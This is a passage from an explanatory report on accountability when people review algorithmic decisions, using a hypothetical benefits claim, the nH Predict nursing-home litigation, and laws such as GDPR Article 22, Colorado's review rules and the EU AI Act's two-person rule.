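Accountability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, take this definition from Bovens, a scholar of public administration, who describes an actor giving an account to a forum. The forum may be a court, an auditor, a professional body, elected representatives or the public, and each needs different information. A tribunal hearing Oakes's appeal needs his payslips and the reasons for the refusal. An auditor is more interested in how many similar refusals the office issues and how many it later reverses.

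A person can cause an outcome without being accountable for it. The payroll clerk at the warehouse helped cause the refusal by paying the holiday money in one month, but has no duty to justify the refusal. The benefits manager has that duty, even if she never saw the payslips, because the decision is legally hers.

Legal liability is also different from having to explain a decision. A court may order the office to compensate Oakes without asking any official to explain what happened. An official may also have to explain a lawful decision to an auditor.

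### What each party must justify

| Party | What it must justify | A question from Oakes's case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, and any claims about its accuracy | Why does one month of high pay raise the score so much? |
| Deploying organisation | Using the system, the thresholds, the routing rule and the staffing | Why does a refusal with a score of 85 skip the panel? |
| First reviewer | The recommendation | Why did you propose refusal without asking about the extra £550? |
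| Second body | Its agreement or objection | What did you check before you agreed? |
| Decision-maker | The result | Why is refusal right, given everything in the file? |

If the developer warned the office that scores are unreliable for people with irregular pay, the office must justify using them on warehouse workers. If the developer never tested for this, the developer must explain why not. In either case, the office is responsible for the thresholds, because they depend on how much harm it thinks a wrongful refusal does, and a software company has no authority to decide that for the office.

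The second body's responsibility depends on the kind of review it does and its power over the decision. A panel that spent ten minutes checking the officer's reasons can defend the view that they support a refusal, but it cannot vouch for a letter it never saw. Under advisory review, the panel answers for its advice, and the manager answers for following or rejecting it. Under concurrence, the panel and the manager share responsibility for the refusal. If the panel withholds its agreement and the claim goes unpaid by default, whoever chose that default should explain why Oakes has no rent money.

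Claims that never reach the second body may have nobody to answer for them. In the hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, the system passed 20 misstated ones, which neither the officer nor the panel saw. A wrongly refused claim with a score of 85 does reach the manager, who must justify the refusal but may have had no say in exempting the claim from the panel. Only the person who set the routing rule can explain the exemption, and there may be no such person if the office kept the software's default settings.

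People harmed by the routing rule are unlikely to find out that no panel read their claim, because the refusal letter looks the same either way. The office therefore needs to name someone who is responsible for the rule, records the reasons for its limits and reports the results of random checks on unrouted claims.

### Many hands

So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He rejected always blaming the person at the top, who may have had no way of knowing about the mistake. He also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, because then no individual has to answer for the decision.

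Thompson would instead look at what each person did or failed to do, what they knew and how free they were to act differently. On this view, a person's responsibility does not shrink as more people share it. If the officer, the panel and the manager could each have opened the payslips, each may be fully responsible for not opening them.

Adding a second body makes the problem worse by adding people who can blame one another. It may also encourage social loafing. But a panel that writes down its own findings can make responsibility clearer. If it records that the extra £550 was holiday pay and the manager still refuses the claim, she cannot say she did not know. If the panel only signs the officer's form, the file contains two approvals but no evidence of what anyone understood.

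Arbitration by one named person helps most, because the ruling has a single author. An unsigned joint ruling by a panel loses much of this advantage.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that human operators can take the blame when an automated system fails, even if they had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

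A second body may protect the case officer from this, either by catching the error or by sharing the blame, but it may also become the new crumple zone. Suppose Oakes's office proposes 200 refusals a week and requires the panel to certify that it has examined every file afresh. At 40 minutes a file, the work takes 8,000 minutes, and the panel has 2,000. Every wrongful refusal will carry the panel members' names, but not the name of the person who set the staffing. The panel is more exposed under concurrence than under advisory review, because no refusal can take effect without its signature.

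Even before a system is in use, an organisation can start to treat its errors as the reviewer's responsibility. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes an April 2021 meeting at the insurer UnitedHealthcare. An internal committee was considering software that points clinicians to the relevant evidence in a request for care. When members asked whether it might introduce bias, they were told that the doctor or nurse reviewing the case had to verify the evidence. This answer described the reviewer's duties but did not address whether the software was biased. The committee also heard that the software cut review time by six to ten minutes a case, though reviewers may have had as long as before to exercise judgement if the time saved was spent searching through files.

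### The nH Predict nursing-home case

nH Predict is a program that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages such care for Medicare Advantage insurers and has been part of UnitedHealth Group since 2020. The program compares each patient with a database of about six million earlier ones.

In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported on Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder, in articles reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. naviHealth repeatedly mentioned the estimate when assessing whether she still qualified for coverage. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited it in stating that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her insurer, Security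 Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. According to medical notes from that month, she was in severe pain and could not dress or use the bathroom without help.

More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The appeal did not settle who should answer for using an estimate based on other patients in a decision about her.

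STAT later reported that naviHealth tied staff performance to the estimates. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), case managers had a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted number of days, which the company later narrowed to 1%. Physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed more time. Employees who did not keep to the predictions risked dismissal, according to STAT's award entry, Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*.

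For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 3% is about 12 hours and 1% is about 4 hours. In the entry, the 1% figure is an overall target, so it may have applied to an average across patients. If so, a case manager could have let one patient stay longer, but other patients would have needed shorter stays.

UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict program decides anyone's coverage. A group of patients and their families sued the company in 2023. In its reply to their demand for documents, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that nH Predict helps staff and families plan for discharge, for example by arranging care at home. It says that about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve coverage but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors,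 all physicians. According to the company, these physicians review each patient individually and do not rely on nH Predict when they deny care.

In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), the patients' lawyers allege that the estimates were recommendations in name only. They say the company did not let employees depart from them and disciplined or dismissed those who did.

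Even on UnitedHealth's account, the estimates can affect who risks a denial. According to the memorandum, coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review a patient's stay, although they ultimately rely on their own clinical judgement to set the schedule. On each date, the coordinator either extends coverage or refers the case to a medical director, who may end it. If two patients have the same needs, the one with the shorter estimate may risk denial sooner. Performance targets like those STAT described would increase this effect, because they would give coordinators a reason to refer patients who were about to outstay their estimates.

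Figures on denials raise concern about the reviews but don't show that nH Predict caused the problem. *Refusal of Recovery* found that UnitedHealthcare refused 1.4% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests. The company told the subcommittee that the program did not decide admissions. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general, covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth admission denials that patients appealed.

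Few patients appeal, however. Across all 19 insurers, every 1,000 requests led to about 120 denials, 22 appeals and 21 reversals. Nobody had to defend the other 98 or so denials because they were not appealed, though the reversal rate might have been much lower for those if they had been. Patients who do appeal sometimes lose. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* describes a UnitedHealthcare patient who lost two appeals and then lost before a judge, even though the insurer sent nobody to the hearing.

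The lawsuit addresses a narrower question than whether anyone can justify the denials. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) explains that the surviving claims concern the insurer's written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. If a physician signed every denial, the insurer might argue that it kept its promise. A patient would still want to know what the physician had checked and whether agreeing to more days would have counted against anyone's performance.

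The court's March 2026 order may provide some of the answers. It required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the program's design goals, including whether it was meant to replace physicians' judgement. The company also had to disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations about this type of care, and what its internal AI Review Board did about nH Predict, but it did not have to disclose the source code. UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of employees had taken part in decisions to end coverage.

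The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has not yet ruled on whether nH Predict replaced physicians. On 1 September, it allowed the defendants to amend their answer and extended the plaintiffs' deadline for naming experts to mid-October (*Minute Entry*, 2026). In July, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to ask UnitedHealthcare whether it still barred AI from making final denials and what it had done to stop predictive tools from unduly influencing clinicians.

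### Green's case against relying on human oversight

A rule that only physicians may deny care reassures patients and regulators, but Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that this kind of reassurance can do harm. Most of the evidence he reviews suggests that people cannot reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong. Rules that require human oversight therefore make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt, and they shift blame for failures from leaders and vendors to frontline staff.

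In Green's main example of shifted blame, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software falsely matched him. The three companies behind the software blamed the officers for not investigating properly. The police chief also blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

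Green also criticises a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence and needs its own justification if it does. The argument applies less well to nH Predict, which could help plan a patient's discharge even if it never affected coverage. But if it does influence review dates, the insurer should be able to justify that.

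Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they adopt it. An agency would publish a report on whether the algorithm suits the decision and whether evidence supports the planned form of human oversight. It could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. People would decide alone where a decision needs a lot of individual judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy. Where the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency could rely mostly on the algorithm. In all other cases, people would decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

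Oakes's office would therefore have to test whether its officers and panel make better decisions with the score than without it. The report would also record why officials bought the system, so that they could not later blame a bad refusal on one officer's carelessness.

### Replies to Green

Some reviewers do correct a system's mistakes. The panels in the London breast-screening study spared nearly 3,900 women without cancer from being recalled, but also dismissed some women who had it. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Trained people with evidence of their own can be useful, so his first claim is too broad if it covers every kind of second body. These cases do not defeat his second claim. Green argues that even perfect reviewers would leave leaders free to avoid explaining why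 they adopted a system, and that good oversight could make an unjust system harder to oppose.

The legal scholar Johann Laux offers a different reply in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Laux agrees that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes designing institutions on that assumption. Democracies already treat officials this way by limiting their terms, requiring reasons, dividing powers and letting courts review decisions. Laux would apply similar principles, including collective decisions and transparency, to the people who oversee AI. A second body is a form of this distrust, since it exists because the first reviewer may be wrong. On Laux's argument, somebody should check the second body too.

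Laux also distinguishes oversight needed to make a decision from oversight that corrects a decision already made. Concurrence is the first kind, and a weak reviewer is especially dangerous there because the decision appears to be the reviewer's own.

This is a better answer to Green than appealing to reviewers' good sense, but it rests on political theory rather than trials of AI oversight. It also partly conflicts with Thompson's concern, because a collective decision protects against one careless or biased person but makes it harder to say afterwards who was responsible. A panel can reduce the conflict by recording each member's vote and reasons.

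Green's proposal has a similar weakness, since public approval could make a flawed system look legitimate just as a human reviewer can. Officials could later blame the people who approved it. Approval also goes out of date. At two London screening services, an AI system flagged far more women than its developers had intended, probably in part because the X-ray machines had changed. An agency would have to justify its system again after changes like that. Laux's checks on reviewers and Green's demand for justification can be combined because they apply at different stages.

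### Assigning responsibility in advance

The simplest protection for Oakes is a single decision-maker who is named on the refusal letter and must be able to explain the refusal without referring him to the panel or the software company. The panel still answers for its own part. When Srinivasan and colleagues tested teams of AI agents, making one agent responsible for the whole program helped more reliably if the team also had a written safety specification. A benefits manager would likewise need a clear statement of what counts as a justified refusal.

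The panel should give its reasons when it agrees as well as when it objects. If only objections require an explanation, nobody can later examine why the panel agreed. The reasons must be short, because five minutes of writing on each of 200 refusals would take half of the panel's 2,000 minutes a week. A sentence that takes one minute to write would take a tenth. For Oakes, the sentence might read, "The tax record shows £1,450 for one month, and I found no payslip explaining it." Anyone who later opened the payslips could see at once what had gone wrong.

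Reviewers also need real power to change the result. On paper, naviHealth's medical directors and coordinators could approve more days. If STAT's account of the targets is right, coordinators who used that power too often risked their jobs. A panel has real power only if it can ask for missing evidence, take the time to read it and object without being penalised.

For the same reason, the panel should report to someone outside the first reviewer's line of management. Oakes's panel works in a different building, but that gives it little independence if the manager who wants the refusals cleared quickly also decides its members' promotions. The coordinators and the medical directors all worked for naviHealth, which is part of UnitedHealth Group. Senior staff still have to judge the panel's work, and they should judge it on accuracy.

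None of this can be checked without records, and records of the model alone are not enough. Cobbe and colleagues propose that organisations document the whole process, from commissioning a system to the effects of its decisions. They base this on English administrative law, under which courts examine how officials reached a decision. They warn of "unwitting opacity", where staff fail to record something because they don't realise it will matter. Recording everything would not solve the problem, because it can invade privacy and bury the useful facts.

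The lawsuit over nH Predict shows how hard it is to reconstruct a process afterwards. By February 2026 UnitedHealth had produced nearly 55,000 pages, and the two sides were still arguing about what else it should disclose. Oakes's office could keep a much shorter record:

- the version of the system, the score and the routing limits, with the name of the person who set them
- what the officer and each panel member saw, and in what order
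- the time each of them had for the case
- each person's view and reasons, including any change of mind
- the manager's decision and the result of any appeal

The entry on time is easy to leave out. Cobbe and colleagues point out that an incomplete record can suggest that the fault lies in the wrong place. If Oakes's file records only that the officer overlooked the payslips, an investigator will probably blame the officer. An entry showing that the office allowed five minutes for each claim would give the investigator reason to question whoever set that limit.

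## What the law requires

Most rules on automated decisions require less than a panel, a named decision-maker and good records, all of which Oakes's office could adopt voluntarily. Some rules apply only if no human was meaningfully involved, and others let the person concerned request a human review afterwards. Only a few laws require a second person to agree before a decision takes effect.

### Meaningful human involvement

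Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a refusal of housing benefit would. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. When an organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

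A rule that covers only "solely" automated decisions seems easy to avoid, because an official could make every refusal partly human by signing it. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

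The law is harder to apply when one organisation calculates the score and another makes the decision. The EU Court of Justice ruled on such a case in December 2023 (SCHUFA, C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA explained its scoring only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

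The Court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's step had counted as a decision, the rules on automated decisions would not have required SCHUFA to explain the score, and the lender generally could not have explained it. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. If a software company supplied the scores to an EU benefit office, and officers refused nearly every claim scoring above 80, the company's score could count as the decision.

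The ruling does not specify how much reliance is too much. Officers who follow the score in 95% of cases might have read every file and usually found the score right, or they might not have opened the files at all. A regulator could not tell which from the rate alone and would have to examine how the officers work.

In March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, put guidance on meaningful human intervention out for consultation. The guidance covers the reviewer, the technology, the work process and the organisation's governance. A reviewer who is short of time or works with a confusing screen may contribute very little, even with full authority to change the result.

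The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. A decision is now "based solely on automated processing" if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers may make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

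The new UK rules allow more automation than the EU's. Organisations may generally automate significant decisions if they tell the people affected about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply when the decision uses sensitive information, such as health data. If nobody had been meaningfully involved in refusing Oakes, the refusal might be lawful, but he would have these rights. The SCHUFA ruling does not bind UK courts, although they may take it into account.

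The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, explained what makes a review meaningful in the 2023 version of its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, before the law changed. Reviewers must actively check the system's recommendation and have real influence on the decision, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. They must also weigh the recommendation against all available data and consider other relevant factors. An officer who saw only the score of 68 and the mismatch in Oakes's income would fail this test because the file also contained the payslips.

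California has a similar test in privacy regulations that apply to automated decisions from 1 January 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the regulations cover a system only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

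### Whether a second signature changes a decision's status

Each of these tests requires only one reviewer who weighs the evidence and can change the result, so having two reviewers does not satisfy any of them if both follow the score without examining the case.

In a Dutch case, Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that two members of its risk team had to agree before it closed an account. A district court accepted in 2021 that these were not solely automated decisions, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be much more than symbolic. The appeal court wanted evidence of what the staff had contributed beyond their agreement.

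A second body can change a decision's legal status if it supplies something the first reviewer lacked. If Oakes's officer had five minutes per claim and no authority to depart from the score, a panel that opened the payslips and could block the refusal would make the human involvement meaningful. If the panel could only advise, the office would have to show that the manager had considered its advice and the evidence.

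Legal status can also differ between claims in the same office. If the officer and the manager routinely follow the score, a refusal that scores 85 and so skips the panel may legally count as solely automated, even though one that scores 68 and goes to the panel does not. An office that tells a regulator about its panel therefore also needs to explain what happens to the refusals that skip it.

These rules give organisations a reason to claim that people are involved in their decisions, because the restrictions on automated decisions don't apply when that involvement is meaningful. Green's warning about oversight that only legitimises a flawed system is therefore especially relevant.

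### Colorado's presumption that the score mattered

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lets people ask for a human review after an adverse decision about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. The right applies if a system "materially influenced" the decision, meaning its output was more than a minor factor and affected the outcome. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner points out in *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) that human involvement does not automatically take a decision outside the law.

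The Colorado Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the main passages. Under Rule 6.2, a score, ranking or recommendation about a person is presumed to have materially influenced the decision if the organisation reviewed it before or while deciding. To rebut the presumption, an employer needs evidence about the person who decided, such as their independent analysis of substantial other information, the time they had, their expertise and their authority. A decision that went against the system's output also counts as evidence.

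Rule 6.3 gives the example of a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. It could not do so if the manager had simply hired the top-ranked candidate. The presumption settles only whether the law covers the decision, not whether the employer discriminated against anyone.

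An earlier version, the October draft, applied the presumption only if the output was also consistent with the decision. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this confused correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reached the same answer as the system would trigger the presumption, so employers would have less reason to pay for human review. The adopted wording that Staney quotes drops the consistency requirement, which makes the presumption broader still.

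Crenshaw is right that agreement does not prove influence. But people who see a wrong recommendation often follow it, as even very experienced radiologists did in Dratsch's experiment, and the rejected applicant cannot know whether the reviewer did the same. The employer can record what the reviewer read and thought, so it makes sense for the employer to carry the burden of proof. The drawback is extra paperwork for careful reviewers who would have reached the same answer without the score.

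Hiding the score from a second body would not necessarily avoid the presumption. Under the adopted rules, an output may also count if the organisation used it to filter or narrow the information people considered, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026). If a system picks 20 applications out of 300 and a panel reads those 20 without seeing their scores, the system has still filtered out the other 280.

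Colorado's law excludes administrative routing, but only where the routing does not materially influence who gets a service. It also excludes tools used solely to organise or route information for human review. An insurer might rely on these exclusions for software that chooses which requests clinicians see. A patient would have a good counterargument if the software marked their request as a likely denial, because that classification could affect the outcome.

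### The review itself

Under the Colorado statute, the reviewer must be trained and have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. They must consider the available, relevant primary evidence and not default to the system's output. They also need enough information to understand what the output is for, its main limitations and the principal factors behind it. These requirements are demanding, but they do not prevent the original decision-maker from being the reviewer. An organisation could apparently comply by asking a trained manager to reconsider her own refusal, which would be a weak safeguard if she had misread the evidence the first time.

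The organisation must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists factors from the adopted rules for deciding what is reasonable, including the possible harm, the cost of the review and whether qualified staff are available. An organisation that declines to review a case must support its choice with specific evidence. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the October draft also included a presumption that review was reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as food or shelter. An organisation could rebut that presumption by showing, for instance, that a review could not change the outcome.

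Review after a refusal takes effect can leave people without help for a long time. According to Staney, the organisation has 30 days after an adverse decision to explain the system's role, 10 days to acknowledge a request for review and 45 days from the request to complete it. AI may not assist in the review. If someone in Oakes's position got the explanation on the 30th day and requested a review at once, the answer might not arrive until the 75th day. A panel that caught the mistake before the refusal took effect would spare him the wait.

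Oakes's office would probably fall outside the law if it were a public office in Colorado. The statute covers decisions about public benefits, but in a letter accompanying the October draft the Department took the view that the law does not apply to state and local governments, and only encouraged them to comply voluntarily. The statute also excludes certain fraud-prevention activities, and an organisation might argue that a score for doubtful claims falls under that exclusion.

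The state cannot yet enforce the law. xAI, an AI company, has challenged it in federal court and has 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask for an injunction. A court order bars the Attorney General from enforcing the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). Only the Attorney General can enforce the rights to notice and review, so a rejected applicant cannot sue under the law over a missing review.

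### Arizona's rule on insurance denials

Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a health insurer's medical director to individually review a claim or prior authorisation request before the insurer denies it on grounds of medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

This protects patients earlier than Colorado's right does, and they do not have to ask for it, but it requires only one doctor. If a nurse or a program proposes the denial, the medical director acts as a second body with the power to block it. Nobody has to check the director's work when the director handles the request from the start.

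The word "solely" also leaves room for dispute. A director who reads an AI system's recommendation, glances at the file and signs has relied on both. Whether the director exercised independent judgement depends on how they used the file, which the patient cannot tell from the denial letter. Many insurers already send possible denials to clinicians, so the law may change their procedures less than its wording suggests. The law would also have done little for Frances Walter, even if she had lived in Arizona, because federal law largely overrides state rules for Medicare Advantage plans.

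### Laws that require a second person's agreement

Three laws come closer to true concurrence: Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, section 3019 of the California Elections Code and section 6751(b) of the US Internal Revenue Code.

| Law | Whose agreement it requires | Default outcome without that agreement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | At least two competent people who separately verify an identification | The organisation may not act on the identification |
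| California Elections Code, section 3019 | Two additional election officials, after a first official finds a mismatch | The county may not reject the signature |
| Internal Revenue Code, section 6751(b) | The immediate supervisor or a designated higher official, in writing | The tax authority may not impose the penalty |

In each case, the default protects the person a wrong decision would harm. None of the three requires a second person to confirm the authorities' decision to take no action against someone.

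### Two people to confirm a face

Article 14(5) bars an organisation from acting on a remote biometric identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Remote biometric identification means identifying people from a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

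"Separately" does not clearly require the second person to work without seeing the first person's answer. Recital 73, which explains the rule, allows the two people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. Under the recital, it may be enough for the system's logs to record both checks. Article 12 requires those logs to identify the people who verified the result, so it is at least possible to ask each of them what they saw.

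Suppose each verifier would wrongly confirm 10% of the system's false matches. If their errors were independent, both would confirm only 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, both would confirm 5.5%, by the formula used earlier for two checkers (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055). Two colleagues checking the same blurred photograph, with the system's match on the screen, could easily make correlated errors. An organisation that wants the full benefit of a second verifier should therefore hide the first verdict from the second verifier, even if the law does not require this.

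The Act exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person rule, but only where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. The exception covers the settings in which a false match could lead to arrest, detention or deportation. A second verifier might have prevented the Detroit police from wrongfully arresting a man after a false facial-recognition match.

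Other safeguards remain for the police. Under Article 26(10), officers who search recorded footage for a suspect generally need authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and subject to judicial review. They also may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. This rule again requires human involvement but not a second verifier. An authorisation allows the search but does not confirm that a matched face belongs to the suspect.

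The two-person rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed its requirements for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, so organisations do not yet have to follow the rule.

### Three officials to reject a signature

California counties compare the signature on each mail ballot envelope with the signatures in the voter's registration record. They may use software, but an official must look at the signatures before the county can reject one. The law presumes that the signature is the voter's. If the official finds multiple, significant and obvious differences, the county can reject the signature only if two more officials each find beyond a reasonable doubt that it differs in these ways from every signature in the record. The county must then notify the voter, who can still confirm the signature and have the vote counted.

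This is the "both must agree" rule with three people. If each official wrongly saw a mismatch in one genuine signature in 20, and their errors were independent, all three would make that mistake on only one in 8,000. The protection is probably weaker than that, because the additional officials know that a colleague has already found a mismatch. The drawback is that a forged signature is accepted if even one of the three has a reasonable doubt about the mismatch.

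The high standard of proof matters as much as the number of officials. Benefit offices often leave the panel to decide how sure it must be before agreeing to a refusal. California's officials have a written standard, so they know which side should win in a doubtful case. The law also limits the extra work to a small number of ballots, since signatures that the county accepts need no further approval.

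### A supervisor for tax penalties, unless a computer calculates them

The US Congress enacted section 6751(b) in 1998, concerned that tax officials were threatening penalties to pressure taxpayers in negotiations. Under the section, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may not impose a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the person who first determined it, or a designated higher official, has personally approved it in writing. Courts have cancelled penalties because the approval was missing or late. However, a supervisor in the same line of management is less independent than Oakes's panel.

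The section exempts some routine penalties, such as those for filing or paying late. It also exempts any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means". In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the US Tax Court applied this exemption to a penalty for substantially understating tax. An IRS program had determined the penalty and produced the notice without human review, so no supervisor had to approve it.

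The exemption is sensible because a computer that applies a fixed formula isn't using a penalty as a bargaining chip, and supervisors would gain little by checking thousands of simple sums. But a program can still produce a wrong penalty by applying the formula correctly to wrong facts, such as when it treats a transfer between a taxpayer's own accounts as income.

The exemption also means that a little human involvement can add a lot of staff time. Suppose the IRS plans to send 10,000 penalty notices, which a program can produce without any staff time. If an officer spent five minutes on each, the work would take about 833 hours. If the officer's judgement counts as the initial determination, a supervisor must also approve each penalty. At ten minutes each, approval adds about 1,667 hours, for a total of 2,500. An agency short of staff can avoid this work by keeping people out of the process.

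Article 22 of privacy law restricts decisions made without a person, so an organisation may add one who does very little to escape the restrictions. Section 6751(b) creates the opposite incentive, because the agency can avoid the need for a second person's concurrence by automating the first person's work. A law that required concurrence for every penalty above a certain amount, whether a person or a program had proposed it, would avoid rewarding full automation.

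Under Treasury regulations from December 2024, a computer-generated penalty no longer counts as automatically calculated if the taxpayer challenges it and an IRS employee considers the challenge before the penalty is imposed. A supervisor must then approve the penalty. Taxpayers who ignore the IRS's letter about the penalty, or don't understand it, get no review by an employee or a supervisor.

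## Measuring whether the review is working

A supervisor who signs every tax penalty satisfies the approval rule whether or not she reads the files. An organisation has to measure a review to learn whether it catches mistakes. The easiest figure to collect is the concurrence rate, the share of reviewed recommendations the reviewer agrees with, but an organisation can learn very little from it alone.

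### Two offices with the same concurrence rate

Suppose two benefit offices each review 1,000 recommendations. In office A, the system errs in 5% of cases, and the reviewers catch 60% of the errors and wrongly reverse 2% of the correct results. In office B, the figures are 10%, 30% and 2.1%.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewers correct | 30 | 30 |
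| Correct results they wrongly reverse | 19 | 19 |
| Concurrence rate | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| Errors left among the agreements | 20 | 70 |
| Final errors | 39 (3.9%) | 89 (8.9%) |

Studying the overrides would not distinguish the offices either, because each has 49, of which 30 are right and 19 wrong. Office B's 50 extra errors are all among the 951 cases where its reviewers agreed with the system. If office A's reviewers moved to office B, about 58 final errors would remain there instead of 89. Weaker reviewing therefore accounts for 31 of the 50 extra errors, and the worse system accounts for the other 19.

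If e is the system's error rate, c the share of errors the reviewers catch and f the share of correct results they reverse, then

override rate = ec + (1 − e)f.

Even if office B knew that e was 10%, its override rate of 4.9% would fit reviewers who catch 49% of errors and never reverse a correct result. It would also fit reviewers who catch no errors and reverse 5.4% of correct results.

The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS reasonably asks whether the officers were using their own judgement, but the rate alone cannot answer that. A low rate, such as the 61% in child protection in Allegheny County, is just as ambiguous. The clearest warning is a reviewer who never overrides a system known to make errors, because, as *Builder, Defender,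 Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, points out, that person is not reviewing.

Five other measures can tell the offices apart, or find errors that neither office's reviewers could see.

| Measure | What goes in | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted cases | Cases with known answers, hidden in normal work | Share of errors caught and of correct results reversed | Plants may differ from real errors |
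| Blind re-review of agreements | A random sample of cases in which the reviewer agreed | Share of agreements that are wrong | Auditors miss errors too |
| Random review of unrouted cases | Cases that never reached the second body | Errors beyond its reach | Rare errors need large samples |
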